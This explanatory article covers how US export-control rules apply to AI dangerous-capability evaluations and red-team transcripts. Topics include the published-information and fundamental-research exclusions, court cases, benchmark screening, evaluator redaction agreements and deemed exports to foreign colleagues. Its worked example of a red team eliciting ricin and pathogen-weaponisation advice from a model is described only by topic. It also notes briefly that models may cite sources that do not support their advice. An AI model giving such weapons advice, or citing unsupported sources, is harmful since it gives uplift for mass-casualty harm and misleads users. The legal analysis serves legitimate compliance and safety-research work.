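A model trained on the public internet can combine public facts into something new, so a developer would be wrong to argue that it can only repeat what is already public. Just Security gives two further reasons why this argument fails.

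Some of the training data may fail the legal tests for published information, particularly the ITAR's, which depend on specified channels. The model's answer to a prompt is also a message to one user, so it has not been distributed to everyone, even if the model is open to everyone.

If a private answer repeats a paragraph from an open-access article, the information in that paragraph is still published, because the exclusion applies to information, not to a particular copy of it. The evaluator therefore has to establish whether a public source contains the information in the answer.

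If a transcript's status is doubtful, an expert can try to match each technical step to a published source. For example, an answer might take a growth method from one paper and a purification method from another, then recommend changing the second method to suit the first. The recommended change may be unpublished even though both methods are published. If that change is what makes production of a listed toxin work, it is also the part of the answer most likely to be controlled. A list of references does not prove that every step is published, since models sometimes cite papers that do not support their advice.

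### The ITAR's narrower list

The ITAR exclude information in the "public domain", which section 120.34 defines by a closed list of channels. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces the definition. It differs from the EAR's, which affects several common ways of releasing an evaluation.

| Channel | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
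| Books and journals | Covered if anyone can buy or subscribe | Covered if sold at newsstands or bookstores, or by open subscription |
| Public libraries | Covered | Covered |
| Open conferences | Covered in any country | Covered only in the United States |
| Open websites | Named expressly | Not named; public release "in any form" counts after government approval |
| Drafts sent to foreign co-authors or reviewers | Covered if meant for publication | Not listed |

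Information presented at an open conference in Singapore can count as published under the EAR without entering the ITAR's public domain. The ITAR's definition of public domain also includes fundamental research at accredited US universities, which might cover some drafts, but it has no general rule for manuscripts under review.

Sources disagree about whether information on a website counts as public domain. Export Law Blog reports that the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls once refused to treat pictures on the internet as public domain because the definition did not mention the internet. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* includes websites that anyone can open. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* lists unrestricted websites as a possibility but warns that whether they qualify depends on which regulations apply. An evaluator who wants to show that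 a weapons-related fact is in the public domain should therefore look for it in a book or journal rather than rely on a web page alone.

The Energy Department's Part 810 rules on nuclear technology have a broader exclusion for published information than the ITAR. According to Stony Brook's overview, they exclude even technology that "has been prepared for publication".

### The dispute over prior approval under the ITAR

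The EAR let a person publish most controlled technology without permission. People have disputed for decades whether the ITAR do too, and the answer matters to an evaluator whose paper contains a model's advice on a military item.

Until 1 January 1985, the ITAR explicitly made anyone who wanted to publish information responsible for obtaining approval. A federal district court's 2016 opinion in *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Department of State* quotes the old text. The State Department repealed the requirement after people raised concerns about the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

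In June 2015 the State Department proposed restoring an approval requirement. Anyone wanting to make technical data public would first need permission from the Department, the Pentagon's Office of Security Review, or another authorized official. Data released without permission would remain controlled, but a person who passed it on would break the law only if they knew permission was missing. The Department said these requirements were "not new" and only made existing law explicit.

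The proposal was half of a joint reform. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed its half in June 2016 with *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, which produced the current EAR definition of "published". The State Department amended its definitions of "export" and "release" at the same time but never adopted its proposed definition of "public domain".

Stagg, a law firm that advises on export controls, sued because it wanted to use published information about defence articles in talks and on its website, but feared prosecution because the government had never approved the information's original release. In 2019 Judge Katherine Polk Failla ruled that the firm needed no licence. According to Courthouse News, she concluded that "nowhere does the ITAR mention, or conceivably imply" that public-domain status depends on prior government authorisation.

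In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State*, Leval (2020), writing for the Second Circuit, agreed that the licensing rule did not cover what the firm wanted to do. Because the firm was in no danger from the rule, the court treated the constitutional question as moot without deciding it, vacated the 2019 judgment and ordered the case dismissed.

Repeating information from a library book is thus fairly safe. The case doesn't settle whether first publication is safe, because Stagg never claimed to hold technical data that was not already public. The State Department can argue that posting new technical data releases them to foreigners, which is an export, and that they enter the public domain only afterwards. Midpage, a legal research service, summarises the 2019 ruling as accepting that uploading controlled data to the public internet can be a deemed export. However, the Department deleted its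 express rule requiring approval and never restored it, and most of the listed channels, such as bookstores and conferences, mention no approval. The repeal makes it credible that first publication needs no approval, but an evaluator who acts on that reading risks criminal penalties, so getting approval before a first release is the only safe course for ITAR content.

The Stagg litigation is also relevant to transcripts. In 2013 the State Department wrote that a party can seldom aggregate public-domain data for application to a defence article without using proprietary information or creating a data set outside the public domain. Aggregating public-domain data in this way is much of what a capable model does when it answers a weapons question. According to Midpage, the 2019 ruling rejected the idea that aggregation or modification alone removes public-domain status. Because the Second Circuit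 vacated the judgment, an evaluator could cite that reasoning but could not count on another court to follow it.

### What the encryption cases add

The free-speech objection comes largely from the 1990s, when the government controlled encryption software as a munition and later under the EAR. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that requiring a licence for such source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it occurs. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for a course. It held that the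 First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain why these cases help less than they appear to. *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. The *Junger* court added that judges should consider what code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it, and later courts have often upheld controls on working software. In 2008 one court let stand an indictment for exporting nuclear simulation software. Earlier, in 1979, a court stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

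The ITAR are still vulnerable to this objection. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that courts expect when officials license speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. Judge Leval notes that the State Department may refuse an ITAR licence whenever it considers refusal "otherwise advisable", and that the regulations exclude its decisions from review under the main statute on agency action. EFF (2015), a digital-rights group, attacked the same system in a brief supporting Defense Distributed, a company that wanted to post files for printing guns. It argued that speech does not lose protection because foreigners can read it. The government later moved most such files to the EAR, so section 734.7 now has a firearm exception.

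For evaluators, the objection is strongest for a paper that explains a method and weakest for working attack code. A transcript with usable weapons instructions falls between the two because, although it is text, a court would closely examine what readers could do with it, as the judge did in the *Progressive* case.

### The Dutch licence for H5N1 research

An American exclusion does not bind a foreign co-author's government. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. The team wanted to publish the work in *Science*, an American journal, but the Dutch government decided that sending the manuscript to the United States required an export licence under the European Union's dual-use regulation.

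That regulation exempted information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which it defined as work aimed mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles and not primarily at a specific practical goal. Fouchier thought the research qualified for the exemption, but he applied for a licence under protest. The government granted it in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

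Erasmus went to court over whether it had needed a licence. In September 2013 a Dutch district court sided with the government. The court read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation exists to prevent the spread of weapons. It found that the work had a practical aim, and that intending to publish the methods did not already put them in the public domain. In July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, reasoning that Erasmus already had its licence and so had nothing to gain from a ruling. It did not decide whether the narrow reading was correct.

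The case went badly for the scientists on the submission of a draft to a foreign journal, which section 734.7 treats generously. An American with a Dutch co-author can rely on that section only for the American's own transfers. The narrow reading of basic research would also cause difficulty for dangerous-capability evaluations, which usually have the openly practical aim of finding out whether a model is safe to release.

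### How benchmark authors screen questions before release

Publication cannot be reversed, so people who build benchmarks on dangerous subjects have had to decide what to leave out. The best-known early example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and hacking. Li and colleagues wrote many of them about knowledge that is close to, or a precursor to, a dangerous skill, and they removed sensitive and export-controlled information before release. A high score therefore suggests that a model has hazardous knowledge, even though the questions do not supply it.

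This screening went further than the EAR require, since posting most EAR-controlled technology takes it outside the regulations. It still makes legal sense because under the ITAR, posting information before seeking approval may itself be a violation. An ITAR check should therefore come before release, even for a benchmark whose authors expect every question to fall under the EAR.

Two other benchmarks handled publication differently in 2025. Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of very hard academic questions, told contributors not to submit questions about weapons. It published most of its questions and kept some private to detect models that had trained on the public ones. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, which its developers kept private and shared selectively. Such questions may measure dangerous skill more directly than WMDP's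 proxies, but selective sharing leaves them unpublished, so an American holder would have to check the answers against entries such as 1E001 and 1E351 before giving them to a Chinese partner.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to use private material without handing it over. It proposes sorting new pathogen data into five tiers, with no restrictions on the lowest, which would contain the vast majority of biological data. For the most hazardous tiers, it recommends secure computing environments where approved researchers run their code on the data and only checked results leave.

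The scheme was designed for training data, but evaluators could adapt it. A developer would connect a model to the environment, the private questions would stay inside, and the partner would receive a score. The questions would remain unpublished and subject to the EAR, but the partner would not see them, so the evaluator would mainly have to classify the score. The evaluator would also have to keep the model's operator from reading the prompts as they arrived, because a developer who logged the test would otherwise have a copy of the questions.

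## Keeping evaluation work within the fundamental-research exclusion

Evaluators may discuss their results with colleagues, some of them foreign, for months before publishing. The exclusion for published information covers the finished paper and drafts on their way to a journal, but not most of these conversations. Section 734.8 of the EAR covers many of them, because it excludes the results of fundamental research from the regulations as soon as they arise, provided the researchers intend to publish them. An American who meets the section's conditions can describe unpublished results to a collaborator in Beijing by video call without an EAR licence, even if the results match a control list entry.

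BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* gives the current text of the exclusion, last updated in January 2025. SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, a compliance page from Stanford's accelerator laboratory, quotes the definition of fundamental research as research "in science, engineering, or mathematics" whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community". The researchers must also have accepted no restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons".

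### The 1985 directive and the preference for classification

The exclusion is based on National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through universities. A study led by Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell, found that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but open scientific communication was a minor route. The White House (1985) cited that finding in the directive and adopted the policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".

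Where national security required control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the directive made classification the mechanism. In a statement issued the same month, the White House told each agency to decide before awarding the money whether classification was appropriate. Researchers would then know at the outset whether their project was secret, and could turn it down if it was. Under export control, by contrast, researchers have to work out for themselves what they may say about each result and to whom.

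The directive is weaker than its reputation because it covers only federally funded work, and its last sentence allows restrictions on unclassified research where existing statutes provide for them. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, written soon afterwards, called that phrase a loophole, and it covers the export control laws. COGR (2001), an association of research universities, said the directive itself established an exclusion from export controls. That overstates its legal effect, because a researcher accused of an unlicensed export has to satisfy the regulations and cannot rely on a presidential policy alone.

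The attacks of September 2001 led to new limits on disclosure, but in June 2008 the Pentagon's acquisition chief, John Young, told defence agencies to place no security restrictions on unclassified fundamental research, according to FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. His successor, Ashton Carter, issued nearly identical guidance in 2010. FAS quotes Carter calling classification "the only appropriate mechanism" when national security requires control.

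### Intent to publish

An evaluation must first count as research before the question of publishing it arises. A study of how well models guide beginners through laboratory work looks like research in science or engineering. A developer's routine check of its own product before release has a weaker claim to being research, since the 1985 directive distinguished fundamental research from industrial development and production. The current EAR definition does not repeat that distinction, and BIS has not ruled on either kind of AI evaluation.

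The researchers must then intend to publish. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that research intended for publication counts even if no journal accepts it. Under section 734.8(b), researchers intend to publish a result to the extent that they are free to publish it without restriction. The words "to the extent" mean that one project can produce some results inside the exclusion and others outside it.

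The exclusion usually covers some parts of an evaluation and not others. The written method and the scores qualify because they will normally go into the paper. A held-out question set does not, because it is kept unpublished. Transcripts can qualify if the team plans to publish them in an appendix, but not if it has decided to withhold them because they contain working instructions.

A later decision to restrict a result can bring it back under the EAR, whatever the reason. If evaluators withhold a transcript purely for public safety, the exclusion no longer covers the transcript, because nobody intends to publish it any more. The project itself may still count as fundamental research, since the definition mentions only proprietary and national-security restrictions.

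Under BIS's note on decisions to withhold a result, the result "becomes" subject to the EAR, which suggests that earlier disclosures are unaffected. If a team discusses an elicitation result with a Chinese co-author in March and decides in April that it is too dangerous to publish, the March conversation was probably lawful, but the team would need to classify the result before discussing it with the co-author again in May. A dated record of the decision is therefore worth keeping. A question set that the team plans to release in two years, once newer models have made it useless, is a harder case because the team intends to publish it but is keeping it secret until then. A cautious evaluator would treat the set as controlled until its release.

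### Restrictions, and the reviews that do no harm

Berkeley Lab tells its staff that they lose the exclusion if they accept either restrictions on publication or citizenship-based limits on who may join the team. So evaluators who sign a contract that keeps Chinese nationals off the project could lose the exclusion even if the contract lets them publish everything.

Not every review of a draft is a restriction in this sense. Paragraph (b) of section 734.8, as the 2024 Code of Federal Regulations prints it, permits three kinds:

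1. a review solely to protect patent rights, if it delays publication only temporarily
2. a review by a sponsor solely to make sure that the paper does not inadvertently reveal proprietary information which the sponsor gave the researchers
3. for scientists at a federal agency or a federally funded research centre, the institution's own system for releasing information.

The limits on the sponsor's review matter most to evaluators. The word "solely" rules out a review that also lets the sponsor soften the conclusions. The sponsor may protect only information that it supplied, so a right to delete the researchers' own findings exceeds what the exclusion allows. Delay is permitted for patent review, but no equivalent protection covers a delay meant to spare a company embarrassment before a product launch.

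Under the notes to paragraph (b), if the government funds a project and can refuse permission to publish, the results fall outside the exclusion until the researchers have satisfied that control and are free to publish. A general reminder in a contract that export laws exist, or that the government may classify information, does not remove results from the exclusion. Researchers who voluntarily submit work for government review may still rely on the exclusion for any release consistent with the outcome of that review. When a restriction expires, the results it kept out can qualify again. For example, an evaluator whose confidentiality duty ends when a model goes on sale may regain the exclusion that day for any results still intended for publication.

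### Inputs stay controlled

The exclusion covers the results of a project, but not controlled technology or software that someone released to the researchers so that they could do the work. SLAC applies the same limit to ITAR material. If a developer lends a university team an unpublished protocol for producing a listed toxin so that the team can grade a model's answers, the protocol remains controlled. The team may be free to tell a Chinese colleague how many steps the model got right, but not to show that colleague the protocol.

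Evaluations can make it hard to distinguish technology that arises during research from technology supplied as an input, a problem laboratory research seldom presents. Suppose a model under test produces controlled technology that is in no published source. The evaluators might say that it arose during their research, since it did not exist until they asked the question. An official might answer that the developer supplied the model and that the information was, in effect, inside it. The wording favours the evaluators, because the rule depends on when the technology arose, and a model's weights are not a document containing the answer. But the argument works only for transcripts that the evaluators mean to publish, which are rarely the dangerous ones. If the developer had already obtained the same answer in its own tests and given the evaluators the transcript, that transcript would plainly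 be an input.

### Companies and nonprofits under the EAR, universities under the ITAR

In 2016, BIS replaced section 734.8's separate paragraphs for universities, federal laboratories, companies and other researchers with a single definition that does not mention the researcher's employer. A company's safety team or a nonprofit testing group can therefore do fundamental research for EAR purposes, if it really is free to publish.

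The ITAR limit the exclusion to accredited American universities, so independent evaluators and developers cannot use it. According to Stony Brook University, university researchers lose it if they accept restrictions on publishing the results or if the government funds the work under specific access and dissemination controls. The ITAR text, which Oklahoma State University quotes beside the EAR's, has no list of reviews that leave the exclusion intact, like the one in section 734.8(b) of the EAR. A university evaluator who has agreed to let a sponsor check for proprietary information therefore clearly keeps the exclusion under the EAR, but can only argue that it still applies under the ITAR.

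Research does not qualify for the fundamental-research exclusion just because it is done on a campus. A jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a Tennessee professor, over data from an Air Force project. If a nonprofit tests whether a model will help design a missile, the exclusion does not cover any ITAR technical data the model produces.

### Testing evaluators' agreements against the conditions

Outside evaluators can rarely test an unreleased model without promising some secrecy. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only researchers directly involved may know what a non-public model can do, when the evaluation will happen or which developer is involved, and they use codenames among themselves. These rules are a sensible way to protect a partner's secrets, but they also put the information outside section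 734.8 while they apply, because the researchers have accepted a proprietary restriction on publishing it.

A developer's right to block publication takes evaluation work outside the fundamental-research exclusion even if the developer never uses that right. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto their review and redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. Until Anthropic approved the text, the reviewers were not free to publish it, so they could not have relied on the exclusion to show a draft to an outside colleague from China. Once the review appeared, it was published information and no longer needed the exclusion.

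The terms changed in October 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it could not publish all of its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company could not veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

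METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first assessment under closer access, disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the post. The evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. METR could report that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the missing material, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf, saying the information was "highly commercially sensitive".

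Based on that letter, the redacted evidence is fairly clearly proprietary and subject to the EAR, because its owner keeps it secret for commercial reasons. The conclusions that Anthropic had no power to remove look like results that METR was always free to publish, and they plausibly qualified for the exclusion even before the post went up. The status of findings that METR reached itself, and that Anthropic could have cut but left in, is uncertain.

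The permitted sponsor's review protects those findings before publication only if Anthropic is a "sponsor" and its right covers only information it supplied. Anthropic gave METR access to the model, but METR is an independent body, and BIS has not said whether lending a model counts as sponsoring research. Anthropic's right over "any non-public information" also seems to go beyond what it supplied, since it would cover METR's own unpublished results. Such deletions can be mixed, as in METR's earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR listed them as details of a checklist of assurances between the two organisations, some background on an interim report, and longer extracts from the model's reasoning. The reasoning extracts came from METR's tests, but METR could see them only because OpenAI gave it access, so a lawyer could class them either as METR's results or as information OpenAI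 supplied.

OpenAI's embedded assessors work under slightly different terms, announced in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A request that an assessor may refuse is not obviously a restriction that the assessor has "accepted". But if the assessor agrees to wait, the findings lose the exclusion during the delay, unless the delay's only purpose is to protect patents. They can regain it when the delay ends. Giving OpenAI time to repair a safeguard might be a good reason for a delay, but section 734.8 does not recognise it.

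Whether work for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, qualifies for the exclusion depends on who does it. CAISI's own scientists may use the permission for federal agencies, so an internal clearance system does not by itself disqualify their work. For an outside group under contract, the answer depends on the contract's terms. If CAISI can forbid publication or limit the team to Americans, the results do not qualify until the government lifts the control. METR belongs to a consortium that the standards agency NIST, CAISI's parent, set up for AI safety work. Membership alone does not necessarily restrict a member's research, but a member may sign stricter terms for a particular test.

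| Arrangement | Plausibly qualifies before publication | Does not qualify | No agency ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| University team testing public models, no restrictions | Method, scores, transcripts meant for the paper | Held-out questions, withheld transcripts | Questions due for release once out of use |
| Evaluator whose developer must approve publication | Nothing until the developer clears it | Anything still under the duty | Whether supplying a model makes a developer a "sponsor" |
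| METR at Anthropic | Conclusions that Anthropic cannot remove | Redacted evidence | METR's own findings that Anthropic could have redacted |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Findings that OpenAI cannot redact and has not delayed | Redacted material; findings during an agreed delay | Effect of a request that the assessor may refuse |
| CAISI's own scientists | Results within the agency's release system | Results that the agency decides to withhold | How the rule applies to joint tests with developers |
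| Contractor for CAISI | Results that the government has cleared | Results that the government may still block | Limits on staff that serve only to protect a developer's secrets |

Many cells are uncertain, but not all of that uncertainty matters in practice. METR's evidence on how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up probably matches no control list entry, so it would be EAR99 even without the exclusion. A confidentiality agreement would usually stop the evaluator from sharing it in any case. The exclusion matters most for listed subjects, above all pathogens, toxins and hacking, where whether a conversation needs a licence can depend on a clause about redactions.

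Evaluators can strengthen their claim to the exclusion by negotiating a clause that lets the developer remove only proprietary information it supplied, and only within a fixed number of days. This closely follows the wording of section 734.8(b). Calling the developer a sponsor in the agreement would also help, although BIS would look at the substance of the relationship. The agreement can list sensitive inputs in a separate schedule so that the secrecy terms for those inputs do not cover the results.

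### Congress, the Defense Department and university research

Recent pressure on university research has mostly come through funding. In 2025 the House of Representatives added the SAFE Research Act to its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have cut off federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with certain Chinese institutions, but Congress left it out of the final law, which was narrower. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), section 215 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 extends conditions on Defense Department funds for fundamental research involving certain academic institutions. It also continues a ban on funding where an individual receives support from an organisation on the "1286 list", the Department's list of foreign institutions it considers a research security risk.

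None of this amends section 734.8. A professor who evaluates models with a listed Chinese university may still be doing fundamental research and be free under the EAR to share the results, but could lose a defence grant over the collaboration. A funding condition that keeps a category of people out of the project also begins to resemble the access controls that take research outside the exclusion. It is unclear whether screening for foreign funding goes that far, and a university should consider this before signing.

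These measures depart from the 1985 directive without repealing it. The directive offered a choice between classified and open work, but agencies increasingly fund unclassified work that is open only to some partners.

### The NSA's request on cryptography research

Evaluation findings at private companies pose the most direct challenge. While testing unreleased models, researchers at two developers separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had reported the findings to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to them. They were not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines.

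The statement mentions no pause in research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency. One of them said Anthropic paused in October, and they said Google's work stopped in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a government request but found it unclear whether every company had complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

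According to Geo News, the NSA was considering further measures, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can ask models to break. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

A request to withhold a method on national-security grounds has no legal force under the EAR, but the method loses the exclusion once a company agrees to it. The method then needs a licence for China if it matches an entry that requires one. The most likely entry is 5E002, which covers technology for products designed to defeat cryptography, among other things. A worked attack on a cipher could match it, but a proof that a mathematical problem is easier than people believed is harder to describe as "required" for building a product,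 and may be EAR99.

Under the NSA's proposal for a voluntary first look, research could stay within the exclusion, because the notes to section 734.8 protect releases consistent with a government review. The proposed clearance requirement would be much more serious because it would restrict who may take part, which would put the research outside the exclusion from the start. Researchers would then need a licence to share controlled results with a foreign cryptographer, even one in the same building. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-Americans might have their own work classified and lose access to it.

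VandeHei likened the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". If management accepts a restriction without announcing it, a researcher may still believe that the results are free to share. An honest mistake would not necessarily protect the researcher or the company from a civil penalty. If a team is asked to restrict its results, it would help to try to get the scope and date of the request in writing.

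The NSA is probably asking because classification, the alternative favoured in 1985, does not fit. Under a 2009 executive order, the government's general power to classify extends to information that it owns, produces, commissions or controls, which ordinarily excludes mathematics that a company funds itself. In 1981 a committee of academics formed at the NSA's urging recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Mandatory clearances would be a much larger step, and Reuters described them as potentially the most stringent American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

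### Whether the exclusion should be narrower

People who want a narrower exclusion can point out that the evidence behind it is old. Corson's panel studied leaks from universities to the Soviet Union when turning a dangerous result into a working system usually took years. An AI developer's test can now yield a usable attack within days, and Reuters' source cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The exclusion also depends on whether researchers intend to publish, however dangerous the result, so it gives the most freedom to those who plan to publish everything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the government's authority in this field, saying that it "correctly has decided they get to make" the decision about who sees such work and when.

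The argument for openness rests partly on doubt that restriction works. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point while restricting their own findings, arguing that cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving attack and that early discovery gives defenders time. On this view, the pause has a drawback because it does not bind attackers elsewhere.

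Secrecy also weakens evaluation. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that nobody can build safety standards on judgments whose basis is hidden. White conceded to a parliamentary committee that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. A foreign government deciding whether to trust an American safety finding faces the same problem as the committee and has less reason to tolerate it.

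The case for narrowing the exclusion is strongest for working attacks and detailed weapons protocols, because a few months' delay could give defenders time to prepare. But changing section 734.8 would be a poor way to get that delay, since a company could still post most technology openly under the separate exclusion for published information. The change would mainly burden conversations before publication, including those in which a foreign co-author spots an error or a foreign evaluator warns that the same weakness exists elsewhere. To prevent publication itself, the government would need either the researchers' agreement or a power that courts might treat as a prior restraint on speech.

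## Sharing evaluation material with foreign colleagues inside the United States

An evaluator needs to know the nationality of everyone who will see a controlled transcript, including colleagues in the same office, unless the exclusion for published information or the one for fundamental research covers it. Under the deemed-export rule, an American who reads the transcript aloud to a British colleague in San Francisco has exported it to Britain. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a tester in Washington who sends results to a British citizen in Palo Alto, which is also an export to Britain.

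The same control list entries that would apply to an email to London determine whether that export needs a licence. Most evaluation material is EAR99, so the rule seldom affects it. Biological tests are the main exception, because their transcripts can match a listed entry and many of the leading specialists are citizens of Canada, Britain or EU countries.

### Who counts as a foreign person

BIS applies the rule to every foreign national in the country, including tourists, students, visiting scholars and diplomats, unless the person is a permanent resident, has become a US citizen or is a "protected person", such as a refugee. An engineer on a work visa is therefore a foreign person no matter how long they have lived in the United States, and applying for a green card does not change this until the government grants it. The ITAR definition of a foreign person in the Code of Federal Regulations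 (2014) also excludes permanent residents and protected individuals, but it includes foreign governments, international organisations and companies that are not set up to do business in the United States.

Permanent residents seem to fall outside the rule because of its wording. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a release to someone inside the United States is an export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". For a green-card holder that country is normally the United States, so there is no foreign destination. A Chinese citizen with a green card may therefore read a transcript about producing ricin that a British colleague on a work visa would need a licence to see. If the green-card holder takes the file to Shanghai, however, that is an ordinary export.

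### How the two regimes assign nationality

When someone has ties to several foreign countries, BIS applies the EAR based on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence "as a general policy". A Chinese citizen who becomes a permanent resident of Canada counts as Canadian, and a British citizen who later obtains permanent residence in China counts as Chinese.

Under the ITAR text that CustomsMobile reproduces, a release to a foreign person is treated as an export to all countries where the person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency". A release to someone who gave up Chinese citizenship twenty years ago therefore still counts as an export to China. Boston College's *Key Definitions* compares the EAR and ITAR rules for its researchers. An employer that records only a person's current passport will have enough information for many EAR decisions but not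 for any ITAR decision.

### Seeing, hearing and having access

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, letting a foreign person look at something is a release only if it "reveals" technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release. A colleague who walks past a screen of text has therefore probably received nothing, but one who reads the step that makes a toxin production method work has received controlled technology, even if reading it took ten seconds.

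The same reasoning applies to shared drives. If a Chinese systems administrator could open a folder of transcripts but never does, there has probably been no release. The company may have trouble proving this unless it keeps access logs. Encrypting the files properly is safer, because BIS says that having access to technology in adequately encrypted form is not a release.

The ITAR's rule on handing over passwords (*§ 120.56*) applies whether or not the person knows that an unauthorised release would result. The EAR's rule requires that knowledge, so a careless administrator has less of a defence under the ITAR.

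For software, the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. Letting a Chinese colleague in California run a compiled hacking tool from entry 4D004 would not be a deemed export, but letting them read its source code would be. The exclusion of object code is of limited use to evaluators, because they write much of their test software in languages such as Python and share it as source code.

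A foreign colleague may also receive controlled technology straight from the model. Just Security warns that developers' internal models may lack the safeguards of the public versions and may be more capable, so a foreign employee who uses one can elicit a controlled answer. In that case the release happens when the employee reads the answer, before anyone has saved a transcript or thought about who should receive it. A company that checks only finished files would miss it. (Whether using a model releases the model itself is a different question, which BIS raised with its June 2026 order to Anthropic.)

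Information that a foreign colleague already has is easier to handle. If a Chinese virologist explains a growth method to an American, nobody has released anything to a foreign person. But if the American corrects the method, the correction may be a release.

### One red team and one transcript

Suppose a developer in San Francisco employs a small biosecurity red team, a group that tests a model by trying to make it misbehave. An American leads it. The other three members, all on work visas, are a British virologist, a Chinese software engineer, and a Canadian chemist who was born in Shanghai and gave up Chinese citizenship on becoming Canadian.

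The team records one long conversation with an unreleased model. The conversation begins with a protocol for a harmless organism, moves on to producing Nipah virus and then ricin, and ends with advice on adapting a pathogen as a weapon. In this example, the technical advice is accurate, no public source contains it, and the developer will not let anyone publish it.

| Part of the transcript | British virologist | Canadian chemist, formerly Chinese | Chinese engineer |
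|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless organism (EAR99) | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Producing Nipah virus (EAR) | No licence | No licence | BIS licence |
| Producing ricin (EAR) | BIS licence | BIS licence | BIS licence |
| Adapting a pathogen as a weapon (ITAR) | State Department approval | State Department approval, probably unobtainable | Practically out of reach |

The British virologist and the Canadian chemist both qualify for the EAR relief for Australia Group members, which depends on nationality and so applies in California as it would in London. But the chemist is subject to the policy of refusing licences for China under the ITAR, which also counts former citizenship. None of the three can use the ITAR exemptions for close allies, because those exclude biological agents.

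If the American lead emails the whole conversation to the team, each person may receive it only if they are allowed to see its most tightly controlled passage. Splitting the file first would let all three work on the opening section and two of them read the section on Nipah virus. The Chinese engineer could still maintain the test software and analyse the scores. However, splitting files this way lowers the quality of the test, because the person who could have spotted a fault in it may never see the answers.

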